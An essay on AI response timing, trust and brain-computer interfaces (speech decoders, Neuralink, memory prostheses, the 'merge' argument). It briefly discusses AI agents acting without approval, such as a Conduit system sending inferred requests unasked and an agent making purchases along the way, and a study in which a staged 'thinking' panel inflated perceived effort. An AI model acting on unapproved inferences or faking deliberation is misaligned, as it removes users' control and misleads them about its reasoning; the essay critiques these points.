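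In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) found that people also read visible "thinking" as effort. They asked 234 people to describe a bad habit and an upsetting situation to a chatbot. Some saw a panel for five seconds before the reply, stating that the chatbot aimed to be either supportive or expert. A separate prompt generated this statement, so it was not a record of how the model reached its answer. The instructions for the advice were the same for everyone.

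People who saw the supportive statement rated the chatbot's empathy 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among those who saw no thinking panel. One wrote that the chatbot "took time to answer me mindfully". The expert statement raised ratings of understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. A few people found the panel annoying, and one complained that it took too long. Because the comparison group had neither the panel nor its five-second delay, the ratings don't separate the effect of the wait from the effect of the words. Cox and colleagues rejected the more advanced GPT-5 for the experiment because it responded too slowly.

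In both experiments, people credited the machine with effort it had not made. A company could therefore make an assistant seem more careful just by slowing it down. This matters for Clark's condition that a person more or less automatically trusts a resource, because trust that depends on a staged pause is not evidence that the resource is reliable. The effect may be limited to text, since the voice characters in virtual reality gained no such credit from their delays.

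### Instant advice and its mistakes

An instant answer has the opposite danger, because it can arrive before the user has formed a view. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone and decided whether each object they passed was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show an AI system's answer. In some blocks of trials the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

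When the advice was right, people were about equally accurate with the fast system (87.1%) and the slow one (90.3%). When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast system and 61.1% with the slow one.

Baker and colleagues call the response to the fast system "blind compliance", which seems too strong. People who blindly followed wrong advice would nearly always have been wrong, but the participants were right about half the time. The experiment also had no condition without AI advice, so it doesn't show how well people would have done alone in such poor light.

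A bigger problem is that the slow system was also more accurate, so the results can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy. Yet people were better at resisting the slow system's mistakes, even though a more accurate adviser normally deserves more trust. The most likely reason is that the delay gave them time to look for themselves. Some may even have answered before the advice appeared.

Resisting advice can also lower accuracy. If the systems made mistakes at their set rates, people were right about 79% of the time overall with the fast system and 87% with the slow one. They would have reached 90% with the slow system by always following its advice. With the fast system, they did barely better than the system would have done alone.

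Baker and colleagues then combined the individual answers by computer to simulate teams. On trials with wrong advice, simulated teams of eight were right 100% of the time with the slow system but only 74.2% with the fast one, because the fast system tended to lead people into the same mistakes. Everyone had worn a cap of electrodes that recorded brain activity from the scalp but wasn't used to send messages or control anything. Adding a computer's reading of these signals to the answers raised the fast teams' accuracy to 81.8%. Live teams that could talk might do better or worse than these simulated ones.

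The result is still a reason for caution about devices fast enough to feel like part of one's thinking. People may trust instant advice automatically, partly because it leaves no time for doubt. A pause of about a second could help when users can judge the matter for themselves, as these people could by looking. It would help Ruth much less, because she can't learn her old colleague's name by looking at him, however long she has.

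### A fast model with a slow one behind it

One proposal pairs two models to get both speed and capability. A fast model stays in the conversation, responds immediately, and passes hard questions to a slower model in the background. Companies already sell the two kinds separately. Google offers Gemini 3.8 Live in a version with extended thinking, and Kim describes one ElevenLabs voice model for natural conversation and another for complex tasks.

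How well a fast model and a slow one work together depends mainly on how well the fast model's errors can be predicted. Suppose the fast model answers in half a second and is right 80% of the time. It passes one question in five to a slow model that takes another 37 seconds and is right 95% of the time, even on hard questions. The average wait is then about eight seconds. If the questions passed on are exactly those the fast model would have got wrong, the pair is right 99% of the time. If they are picked at random, the wait is the same but the pair is right only 83% of the time, three percentage points better than the fast model alone.

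Alternatively, the fast model could answer everything while the slow one checks its answers and sends corrections. That would work well for drafting a report, because the writer can revise a sentence later. In conversation, Ruth would have greeted the man by the wrong name half a minute before the correction arrived. If Baker and colleagues are right about instant advice, people would also have trouble ignoring the first answer, even when they knew a better one was coming.

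The slow model is most useful if it finishes before the question comes up. The night before the conference, it could spend an hour matching the list of delegates to Ruth's old messages and photographs, and write a line about each person. The earpiece would then only have to recognise a face and find the right line. An hour of work is far too slow to be a step in someone's reasoning, but its results can be available in half a second. Otto's notebook works the same way. It doesn't matter how long he took to write down the museum's address, as long as he can find it quickly when he wants to go there.

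## What can current brain-computer interfaces carry, and how fast?

Someone who types 40 words a minute needs 30 seconds to write a 20-word question, far longer than a fast chat model takes to start answering it. A BCI could save some of that time if it let people produce words faster than they can type, and the fastest implants now do. IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that a trial participant with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the muscles, reached 75 words a minute in the first week of using an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. At that speed the question takes 16 seconds. Saying it aloud takes about eight, so an implant would slow down anyone who can still speak normally.

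### From electrode to word

Most speech BCIs record from the part of the motor cortex that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and voice box. When a paralysed person tries to speak, this area still produces the commands for speaking, but the muscles don't carry them out. The engineer Cheol Jun Cho says in an article by Ellery for the University of California that his team decodes these commands "after we've decided what to say". Such a BCI therefore doesn't read the thinking that leads to a sentence.

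Electrodes that penetrate the cortex can record individual nerve cells, while electrodes on its surface record the combined activity of many. Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues (2026) explain in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* that rigid penetrating electrodes can cause scarring, which weakens the signal. Surface electrodes do less damage but give less detail.

An implant can record far more data than it can safely send by radio. One with 1,000 electrodes would produce 200 million bits per second if it measured the voltage at each electrode 20,000 times a second, using ten bits per measurement. The implant therefore has to reduce the signals to a few useful features before sending them. For example, it might count the times cells fire near each electrode every 20 ms. At four bits per count, this leaves 200,000 bits per second, a thousandth of the original amount.

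A neural network then converts the features into probabilities for phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. To train it, researchers ask the user to try to say sentences shown on a screen, so they know which sounds the signals should represent. A language model combines these probabilities with the patterns of ordinary English to find the most likely words, and other software displays or speaks them. Moving a cursor needs no language model, because the decoder only has to work out a direction, a speed and when to click.

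Paradromics, another company that makes brain implants, points out that recording, decoding and output all add to the delay. The early steps can add little, with 20 ms to count spikes and a few milliseconds more to run the neural network on a fast computer. The language model adds a much longer delay if it waits for the end of the sentence.

### Why wait for the whole sentence?

The sounds *p* and *b* need almost the same lip movements, so a decoder can easily confuse "pear" with "bear". Suppose someone tries to say "The pear is ripe", and the brain signals favour "bear" by 60% to 40%. If "is ripe" is 50 times as likely to follow "pear" as "bear", those two words change the odds to 0.4 × 50 against 0.6, which makes "pear" about 97% likely. A system that speaks each word as soon as it decodes it would have said "bear" before it could use the later words to correct the mistake.

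*An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* describes a system that reads each sentence aloud after the user has finished it. The user, a man in his forties with ALS, had 256 electrodes in his speech motor cortex. After 30 minutes of training data, the system identified 99.6% of his words correctly with a 50-word vocabulary. The next day the researchers expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words, and accuracy was 90.2% after another 1.4 hours of data. It later rose to 97.5% and was still at that level more than eight months after the operation.

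According to *A Lost Voice Regained*, the system produced 100 candidate sentences, a language model re-ranked them, and a synthetic voice read out the best one. The man could see the words on a screen as he tried to say them, but the voice came only at the end of the sentence. He conversed at about 32 words a minute, so his listener would hear the first word of an eight-word sentence about 15 seconds after he had tried to say it.

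### A voice that keeps up with its user

Two teams reported in 2025 that they had removed most of this delay. In *A streaming brain-to-voice neuroprosthesis to restore naturalistic communication*, Littlejohn, Cho and colleagues worked with Ann, a paralysed woman who can't make speech sounds. Her previous system took about eight seconds to produce a sentence. The new one decodes her brain signals in steps of 80 ms, and she hears the first sound within a second of starting to speak. The delay is longer than one step because the decoder may wait several steps until it has enough evidence to output a sound.

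The researchers could not record Ann's voice for training, so they generated the target sounds with a text-to-speech model and made the result resemble her voice before her injury. Her median speed was 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words. Ellery reports that the new system was as accurate as the slower one. It could also produce words absent from its training data, such as "Alpha" and "Bravo".

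Ann told the researchers that she felt more in control with the streaming voice than with her previous system, and that hearing her own voice almost at once increased her sense of embodiment. Her impressions fit the experiments in which delay weakened the sense of agency, though one user's impressions can't establish how much delay is too much.

The other team, Wairagkar and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, reported in *Nature* on the same man who had used the 97.5% accurate text system. Their decoder turned his brain activity directly into sound in real time, rather than into words, so it had no fixed vocabulary. UC Davis gives the delay from brain signal to loudspeaker as 25 ms, about as long as people normally take to hear their own voice. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* gives less than 10 ms, which probably covers only the decoding.

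The man could also control how he spoke. Naddaf (2025) reports that the system detected which words he stressed and changed the tone of the synthetic voice to match, whereas earlier BCIs produced monotone speech. He could sing short melodies. The voice stayed silent when he coughed or other people were talking nearby.

It was much harder to understand than the text system, though. Particle.news' *UC Davis Neural Interface Delivers Expressive Speech in 10 Milliseconds* reports that listeners understood roughly 60% of its words, compared with 4% of the man's own. The 60% isn't strictly comparable with the text system's 97.5%, which measured words on a screen. But the man and the electrodes were the same, and such a large gap suggests that a speech BCI gains a lot from a language model and time to use it.

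Speech interfaces had achieved short delays by 2009. *A Wireless Brain-Machine Interface for Real-Time Speech Synthesis* reported that year that an almost completely paralysed volunteer heard the decoded sound within 50 ms. He could produce only vowels, but with practice he raised his success rate from 45% to 70% when aiming for one of three. Since then, engineers have mainly learned to decode much more speech at that speed.

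### Words that nobody tries to say aloud

Attempting to speak can be exhausting for someone with weak breathing. Kunz and colleagues (*Cell*, 2025) tested whether a BCI could instead decode inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves. They recorded from the motor cortex of four people with ALS or a stroke. The decoder got between 14% and 33% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary, and between 26% and 54% wrong with a 125,000-word vocabulary.

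Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* reports that participants could communicate at about 120 to 150 words a minute with no more effort than thinking of the words. That is close to the speed of ordinary conversation, but with a large vocabulary, one word in four was wrong even in the best result.

Kunz and colleagues also found that the decoder could sometimes pick up inner speech that people weren't trying to communicate, such as silent counting. They tested a safeguard in which the system decoded nothing until the user imagined saying a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. Paradromics reported in September 2026 that its first participant's attempted and imagined speech produced distinct patterns, which might offer another way to distinguish the two.

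Inner speech is closer to thinking than the commands for moving the tongue are, but it still consists of words. If Ruth can't remember an old colleague's name, she has no inner word for a decoder to detect.

### A fast test and an ordinary day

The system used by Neuralink's participant was fast and made fairly few errors, getting 5.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words. Mavrych and colleagues list two earlier systems that were about as fast, at 62 and 78 words a minute, but had error rates of 23.8% and 25%.

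The 75 words a minute may not be a conversational speed. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) points out that Neuralink hasn't said whether the figure was a peak or an average, or whether the participant was given the sentences in advance. Someone copying a sentence doesn't need time to decide what to say. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people, and the trial is mainly meant to check the implant's safety over 12 months.

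Even a low error rate per word can put mistakes in many sentences. If errors were independent, a rate of 5.8% per word would leave about 55% of ten-word sentences correct (0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55), and a rate of 2.5% would leave about 78% correct. Real errors tend to cluster, so the actual percentages would probably be higher.

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Casey Harrell, the man with ALS in the two Davis experiments. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* describes a version of the text system that he used at home, which let him rate each sentence and correct it with a cursor. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports more than 99% word accuracy in tests. In daily use, Harrell rated 92% of his sentences as accurate or mostly correct.

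He produced over 183,000 sentences in more than 3,800 hours across 19 months, or about 48 an hour. Even at 32 words a minute, he could have produced several times as many. He spent much of the day listening, thinking or working, so doubling the decoder's speed would not have doubled what he said. A shorter delay might help him more, since other people would be less likely to start talking before his sentence came out.

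The table compares the main speech results. Each comes from one person, except for the inner-speech result, which comes from four.

| System | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Accuracy | Delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text read out by a voice | 125,000 | About 32 | 97.5% of words | Until the end of the sentence | *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* |
| Streaming voice | 1,024 | 47.5 | Same as her slower system | Up to 1 s | Littlejohn and colleagues |
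| Instant voice | Unlimited | User's own pace | Listeners understood about 60% | 25 ms | Wairagkar and colleagues |
| Inner speech | 125,000 | 120–150 | 46–74% of words | No comparable figure | Kunz and colleagues |
| Neuralink's speech trial | 125,000 | 75 | 94.2% of words | Not disclosed | IT之家 |

No system in the table is both instant and highly accurate. A user might do best with two of them, an instant voice for a laugh or a quick "no" and a slower one for sentences where every word matters.

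### From moving a cursor to giving an order

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. The user selects targets on a grid, and the rate is

*B* = log₂(*N* − 1) × (*C* − *E*)/*t*,

where *N* is the number of possible targets, *C* and *E* are the numbers of correct and wrong selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection counts for about 9.8 bits. Someone who makes one correct selection every second and no mistakes therefore scores 9.8 bits per second.

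Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that able-bodied people score about 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that several of Neuralink's 21 users had done better. One passed 10 in his first week. Users had also typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports up to 22 words a minute for two people with implants from BrainGate, a long-running research programme.

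A single implant may be able to support both speech and cursor control. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, a participant used signals from the speech area to control a cursor at 2.90 bits per second after 40 seconds of calibration. That is much slower than a mouse, but he could use it to operate his own computer.

Speech carries information about as fast as a good cursor. By a common estimate of one bit per letter, an English word carries five or six bits, so 75 words a minute is about seven bits per second. Each word would carry about 17 bits if all 125,000 words were equally likely, but English is predictable. Speech does have another advantage, since a sentence can describe a goal, whereas a click can only select something already on the screen.

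Neuralink's engineers used this advantage in October 2026, when they connected a participant's implant to Grok, the AI assistant from Musk's companies. 新智元's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026) reports that they built the prototype and seven other features in 72 hours at the participant's home. The participant, Kenneth, has had ALS for seven years. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer. In the demonstration, it opened YouTube. With a cursor, a task might take him dozens or hundreds of small steps, and he would have to watch them all.

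The prototype sends Grok a finished instruction, as does any BCI that only types prompts. The implant replaces Kenneth's hands and voice, as it did when he used it to call his wife.

### How much of the action is the user's?

A hundred selections on the 900-square grid would take about 980 bits, while a ten-word instruction carries 50 or 60 bits. If Kenneth gives the instruction and an agent makes the selections, the agent supplies most of the detail, but that doesn't settle whose action it is. Someone who signs a contract adds one yes-or-no decision to thousands of words written by a lawyer. Signing is still her act, provided that she knew what she was signing and could have refused.

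Other systems infer the user's goal instead of waiting for the user to state it. Lee and colleagues tested one such system, an AI copilot, in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Three able-bodied people and one person paralysed from the waist down wore caps of electrodes, which give weaker signals than implants. A decoder turned the signals into cursor movements, and the copilot estimated which target the person was aiming for and helped steer the cursor towards it.

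With this help, the paralysed participant hit targets 3.9 times as often. A second copilot used a camera to help control a robotic arm. With this copilot, the same participant moved four blocks to new positions in about six and a half minutes, but could not complete the task without it.

A copilot helps by reducing the information the user has to supply. Choosing one of eight equally likely targets takes three bits, but if the copilot can rule out all except two, one bit is enough. However, it may also rule out what the user wants. Someone who reaches for the salt every evening may one day want the vinegar, and a copilot trained on the usual choice could pull the arm the wrong way. A higher average success rate could hide more failures on unusual choices, which depend most on the user's own intention, so a good test would ask users to pursue unlikely goals and compare their success with and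 without the copilot.

The language model in a speech BCI has the same weakness. It makes sentences more accurate by favouring likely words, which may turn an unusual remark into an ordinary one. 江流川 notes that misreading a word crucial to the meaning can affect safety. Word error rate doesn't measure this risk, because it counts dropping "not" from "I do not want the operation" the same as dropping "the".

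Users can't rely on their feeling of control to detect such interference. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people felt more in control of the dot when the computer ignored their wrong key presses. A copilot that usually guesses correctly could have the same effect.

Confirmation is a better protection. *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (The News International, 2026) describes a September 2026 demonstration in which Kenneth started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. Confirming takes time, but it means he approved the words. With an agent, confirming the instruction is not enough, because the user hasn't approved the steps the agent will choose. When Kenneth asks Grok to open a video, the goal is clearly his. If Grok bought something along the way, the purchase would be his only in the sense that an assistant's mistake is their employer's,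 and he would need a quick way to stop it.

### Why is it harder to write to a brain than to read from one?

All these systems carry information out of the brain. Mavrych and colleagues point out that speech implants do not send information back by stimulating the brain, so users learn what the system has produced when they hear or read it.

Other devices send signals into the nervous system. Cochlear implants, the most successful of these, stimulate the nerve of the inner ear so that deaf people can hear. Electrodes in the touch area of the cortex can produce stable, precise sensations that help people handle objects with a robotic hand. Deep brain stimulation sends pulses to regions far below the cortex to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, and newer versions adjust the pulses to the patient's brain rhythms. The pulses change how a brain circuit works but don't give the patient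 information.

Reading from the brain is easier than writing to it, partly because a decoder can work without anyone understanding how the brain encodes language. The decoder only needs a statistical link between recorded signals and known sentences, and a user can provide hundreds of examples in a few hours. To write a thought, engineers would have to produce a pattern of activity that the brain treats as that thought. An electrode's current spreads to many nerve cells, and asking the person may be the only way to find out what a pattern feels like.

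Sounds and touch are easier to write into the nervous system because the body arranges them in maps. High notes stimulate one end of the cochlea and low notes the other, and neighbouring parts of the hand have neighbouring areas in the cortex. An engineer can therefore choose roughly what someone will hear or feel by choosing an electrode. Nobody has found a similar map for names, with "Martin" at one electrode and "Michael" at the next.

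An implant could still spell a name through touch. Sensations in five fingertips, each on or off, give 32 combinations, enough for the alphabet. At two letters a second, "Martin" would take three seconds. Ruth would have to learn the code and read it, much as a blind person reads Braille. The signal would bypass her skin, but she would still have to perceive it, so the signal would not meet Chalmers's condition of direct availability.

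### A prosthesis for forming memories

The closest existing device to an external memory component is a hippocampal prosthesis developed by Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and colleagues. The hippocampus, which helps to form new memories, passes signals from an area called CA3 to another called CA1. Berger proposed modelling this step mathematically, so that a device could record the input from CA3 and produce the output that CA1 should give. In rats, stimulation based on such a model improved memory after a drug disrupted the hippocampus.

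Hampson and colleagues reported the first human test in 2018, in the *Journal of Neural Engineering*. Their participants were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. Each patient saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. The researchers recorded nerve cells in two areas of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1, and fitted a model that predicted the firing in CA1 from the firing in CA3. Then, while the patient was looking at a new picture, they stimulated CA1 in the pattern the model predicted for successful memory.

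Stimulation improved performance on this task by 37% and later recognition of the pictures by 35%. These are relative improvements, so a 37% gain would take someone who was right half the time to about 69%, not 87%.

A later experiment, which the team published in 2024, had more mixed results. The researchers used fixed patterns of stimulation meant to help patients remember particular kinds of picture, such as animals or buildings. They compared performance for each patient and each kind of picture, and found a significant change in 22.4% of comparisons. Improvements outnumbered declines by almost two to one, so stimulation made memory worse in roughly 7% or 8% of comparisons. The results were better for patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. Their performance changed in 37.9% of comparisons, and improvements outnumbered declines by more than four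 to one.

The design is much like Diva's circuit, since the patient doesn't have to perceive what the device sends back. If it replaced a damaged connection between CA3 and CA1, even Adams and Aizawa might accept it as part of the patient's memory. In the human experiments, though, the patient's own hippocampus still worked, so the device assisted a process already under way. The tests were also short and used temporary electrodes in hospital patients, so they can't show whether the benefit would last in daily life.

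Unlike Otto's notebook, the prosthesis stores no facts. The patient sees the picture with their own eyes, and the device only makes the brain more likely to retain it. Connecting the device to a language model would not give the patient access to what the model contains, because nobody knows which pattern of stimulation would represent a fact the patient has never learned. Otto loses the museum's address if he loses his notebook, but a patient who learned the address with the prosthesis's help would presumably still know it after surgeons removed the electrodes.

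## Would a faster link than eyes and fingers join AI to thought?

Neuralink makes implants for people who can't move or speak, but its founder, Elon Musk, wants healthy people to have them too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes remarks from 2018 in which he said the company's long-term purpose was to make people "symbiotic with AI". He thought people have "a bandwidth problem" because communicating with fingers is too slow. People in Silicon Valley call the proposed union of human and artificial intelligence the Merge.

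The strongest argument that a faster link would join AI to thought starts from habits people already have. They keep phone numbers, routes and appointments on their phones, and many ask an AI assistant before trying to work something out. They can read the answers fairly quickly, but typing or speaking their questions is slower. At about one bit per letter, someone who reads 240 words a minute takes in 20 bits per second, while someone who types 40 words a minute sends only 3.3. A fast language model can write several hundred words in a second. If machines keep getting faster and people don't, people will have to either slow the machines down or let them act unsupervised. An implant that carried intentions straight out of the brain might let them avoid that choice. It would also always be available and take little effort to use, so it could meet Clark's conditions for an extended mind more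 easily than a phone does.

Stanford's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* reports that Musk also sees merging with AI as protection against an AI that decides to wipe out humanity. In July 2020, he tweeted "If you can't beat em, join em" and called it Neuralink's mission statement. But a faster link would not make an AI system obey its instructions, and a link that could also write to the brain would give a hostile system a new way to affect people.

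According to Stanford, Neuralink eventually aims to build a "whole brain interface" that connects biological and artificial intelligence more closely. Vance, in *The Merge*, a 2026 cover story for LIFE magazine, reports that Musk still expects humans and machines to become one. The company's devices do much less. Vance profiles Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, and writes of AI "fused right into his brain", but the electrodes are in Arbaugh's motor cortex and let him move a cursor, so he uses an AI system much as anyone with a mouse does.

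Merge Labs, which OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman co-founded with several neurotechnology researchers, is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* describes its mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence" through interfaces with much higher bandwidth. The company raised $252 million in January 2026. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in $250m seed round led by Sam Altman* puts its valuation at roughly $850 million. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* reports that it was focusing on non-invasive technology and still doing early research. It doesn't seem to have shown a device in public since.

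Another company, Conduit, hopes to save people from putting their requests into words. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) imagines a morning in 2027 when someone wearing a headband looks at plots made by an AI agent and is confused by the labels. Conduit's model turns this vague reaction into a written request for clearer labels and sends it without waiting for approval. This is a prediction, but putting requests into words does take time. Wording a typed question took 30 of the 79 seconds in the earlier example of a fast chat model.

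A formula in *Leverage Laws* (2026) shows how much time a faster output link could save. If an exchange carries *I* bits and a fraction α of them go from the person to the machine, it takes

*t* = α*I*/ρ_in + (1 − α)*I*/ρ_out,

where ρ_in is the rate at which the person sends information and ρ_out the rate at which they take it in. A 20-word question and a 100-word answer come to about 600 bits, and the person sends a sixth of them. With typing at 3.3 bits per second and reading at 20, the exchange takes 30 + 25 = 55 seconds. If an implant sent the question ten times as fast, it would take 28 seconds. If the implant were a thousand times as fast, it would still take 25, because the person has to read the answer.

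### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister doubt that people have much more information to send than they already send. They estimate that human behaviour runs at about ten bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that this rate can be thought of as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. It counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key a typist presses, and not how hard they press it.

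One of their examples is an expert typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or ten keystrokes a second. At one bit per letter, the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 letters/word × 1 bit/letter = 10 bits/s.

Expert typists depend on the predictability of English, and they slow down sharply when they have to type random letters.

Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks in which people take in all the information before they act on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, put on a blindfold and solve it. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Blindfolded cubers spend about as long studying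 the cube as solving it, whereas if movement were the main bottleneck, studying should be much faster.

Zheng and Meister call the belief that a rich inner life is waiting to be expressed "the Musk illusion". Someone who could do any of about a thousand things in the next second may feel able to do all of them at once, but can do only one at a time. They suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that he would communicate through the implant at about ten bits per second.

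### What the estimate leaves out

The figure of ten bits per second is less certain than it looks. Zheng and Meister's own table lists about 13 bits per second for listening to English, 28 to 45 for reading it and 39 for speech in 17 languages. Listeners can keep up with speakers, so much of the difference between the listening and speech figures must come from how researchers count. They calculated the figure of 39 by predicting each syllable only from the one before it, whereas the estimate of one bit per letter is based on a reader using a much longer stretch of text. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, report estimates from 18 bits per second for text to 52 for cognition.

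This uncertainty does little to support the merge argument. Ordinary speech at 150 words a minute carries about 12.5 bits per second by the stricter count and about 39 by the looser one, and both figures are already near the top of their measured ranges. An implant might let a slow typist send several times as much, but these measurements give no reason to expect a thousand times as much.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He accepts the estimate for conscious tasks. That rate seems relevant to telling an AI system what to do, but it would be the wrong one for designing a robotic leg.

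Although behaviour conveys information slowly, an implant may still need detailed recordings to recover the signal behind it. Angle, in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, compares this to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a number plate to extract a few characters. Angle works for the implant maker Paradromics, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the point holds, and it is consistent with the accuracy that speech implants have gained from richer recordings.

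Angle also argues that completing a task is only part of what people want. He imagines a game in which a player throws a ball at the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and at the right hoop when it shows a dog. Choosing the hoop takes only one bit of information, so a robot could throw the ball on the player's instructions, but the player would miss the fun of throwing it. This is a good reason to give paralysed people finer control, but a much weaker reason to give it to healthy people, who can already throw.

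Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more open to Musk's view. Existing measurements come from people doing fixed tasks with their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain. Jiang considers the size of that stream an open empirical question. But an implant that read more of the brain would also pick up words the person had considered and rejected. Jiang therefore distinguishes what a device can record, what it can decode and what the person is willing to express, and expects diminishing gains as recording capacity grows.

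An example imagined by Bashkansky shows why the last step matters. While making coffee, the wearer briefly thinks about what to say to a job candidate the next day, and the AI agent starts updating a chart for the meeting. The wearer may be pleased, but never asked for the update. The wearer could check each request first, but that would limit the speed of the link. Reading a ten-word request takes about 2.5 seconds, so a person who read every request before approving it could send only about 20 bits per second, however many electrodes they had.

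### More input than the brain can use

Another objection, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant from a screen, without the risks of surgery. The retina can send the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and the visual cortex is already adapted to interpreting them. The University of Pennsylvania's *What are the main challenges in connecting brains to devices?* gives the example of a chess player, who can follow a computer's advice without having the computer built in.

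According to *Vision* (2025), people can recognise only about 40 bits of visual information per second. By Bostrom's figure for the retina, about 250,000 bits arrive for every bit they recognise. Bostrom concluded that sending the brain more data would hardly speed up thinking unless engineers also upgraded the machinery that interprets it, which includes most of the brain.

His point about the eye doesn't answer Musk's complaint about the fingers. It also assumes that a screen can present the data in a usable form. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2022), in *Prosthetic connectivity*, argues that some data would look like static on a screen. If thousands of small squares each showed a different number, the viewer would have to find the relevant one and keep looking at it. An implant could always deliver each number to the same few nerve cells, and the brain might learn to use those cells directly. This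 could suit data with no natural picture, such as the internal activity of a neural network. Benson-Tilsen thinks an implant that provided a compass or infrared vision would not improve on special glasses enough to justify brain surgery.

Some people also want the experience that a sense provides. Zheng and Meister note that after decades of work on retinal implants, patients who have them are still legally blind, and suggest that a computer describe the scene to them in words. Angle agrees that a description may be more useful than a hundred flashes of light, but says it won't satisfy someone who wants to see their children's faces again.

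### Two systems without a common code

Even a link with enormous bandwidth would have to carry signals that the receiver could interpret. Bostrom points out that computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, whereas each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, shaped by that person's experience. Copying the activity of one person's nerve cells into another's brain would therefore not copy the thought. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* makes the related point that neural codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. An engineer who sees a cell fire twelve times learns nothing about a sentence without knowing which sentences have accompanied that response before.

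An experiment from 2014 shows how people can communicate without solving this problem. In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, a person in India sent the word "hola" to a person in France. A five-bit cipher turned the four letters into 20 bits, which the sender transmitted seven times, for a total of 140. A computer read each bit from the sender's brain activity and emailed it to France, where a robot delivered magnetic pulses to the receiver's head. The receiver reported the bits, and software decoded them. The link between the two brains carried only zeros and ones, which stood for "hola" because of a code the researchers had chosen.

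A richer link would have to develop its own code, with the brain and the AI both learning it. Speech decoders already learn from sentences that the user tries to say, but the brain adapts too. AlphaGalileo's *Controlling prostheses with the power of thought* describes research at the German Primate Center which found that learning to control an interface changed movement planning across both frontal and parietal areas of the cortex. Skills would also be hard to transfer because they depend on the body. Jiang observes that a pianist's brain activity would suit another person only if it also matched their hands, muscles and earlier training.

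There is some evidence that the codes are less private than this suggests. Xie and Alanwar review experiments in which a listener's brain activity became coupled to a storyteller's, and the coupling disappeared when communication failed. Language models represent each word in context as an embedding, a long list of numbers. Researchers can use these embeddings to track a word in the speaker's brain before they say it and in the listener's brain after they hear it. When speakers of English, Chinese and French heard the same story, their brain activity fitted one common conceptual space, and models trained on the three languages learned the same space.

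Two maps of a city can show the same layout even if one is upside down and at a different scale, so a traveller who matches a few landmarks can work out the rest. Similarly, if brains and language models arrange meanings in similar ways, a decoder might need only a few examples from a new user to line the two up. Bashkansky hopes for something like this by 2030, with AI companies training their models to work directly with Conduit's encoded thoughts.

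But the match is only partial. Xie and Alanwar also describe a study of common nouns such as "penguin", which found between five and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. Each person assumed that others shared theirs. Language models reproduce the boundaries of human categories but lose some of the finer distinctions. A model also can't learn from a shared space what only Ruth knows, such as which colleague once lent her an umbrella. Most of the evidence concerns reading language from the brain, which is easier than writing to it.

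### Millions of new connections

The ten-bit estimate concerns what a person chooses to do, but signals between parts of the brain carry far more information. Benson-Tilsen therefore proposes increasing intelligence by adding connections within the brain. Electrodes would detect when nerve cells fire, and wires or radio signals would relay this to other electrodes, which would excite cells in a distant area.

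More than half of the cerebrum, the largest part of the brain, is white matter, which consists of long nerve fibres. Fast fibres are thick, so the brain doesn't have room for every connection that might be useful. If wires take up less space than fibres, as Benson-Tilsen supposes, they could add connections that the brain had no room to evolve. These might let distant areas work together on abstract problems.

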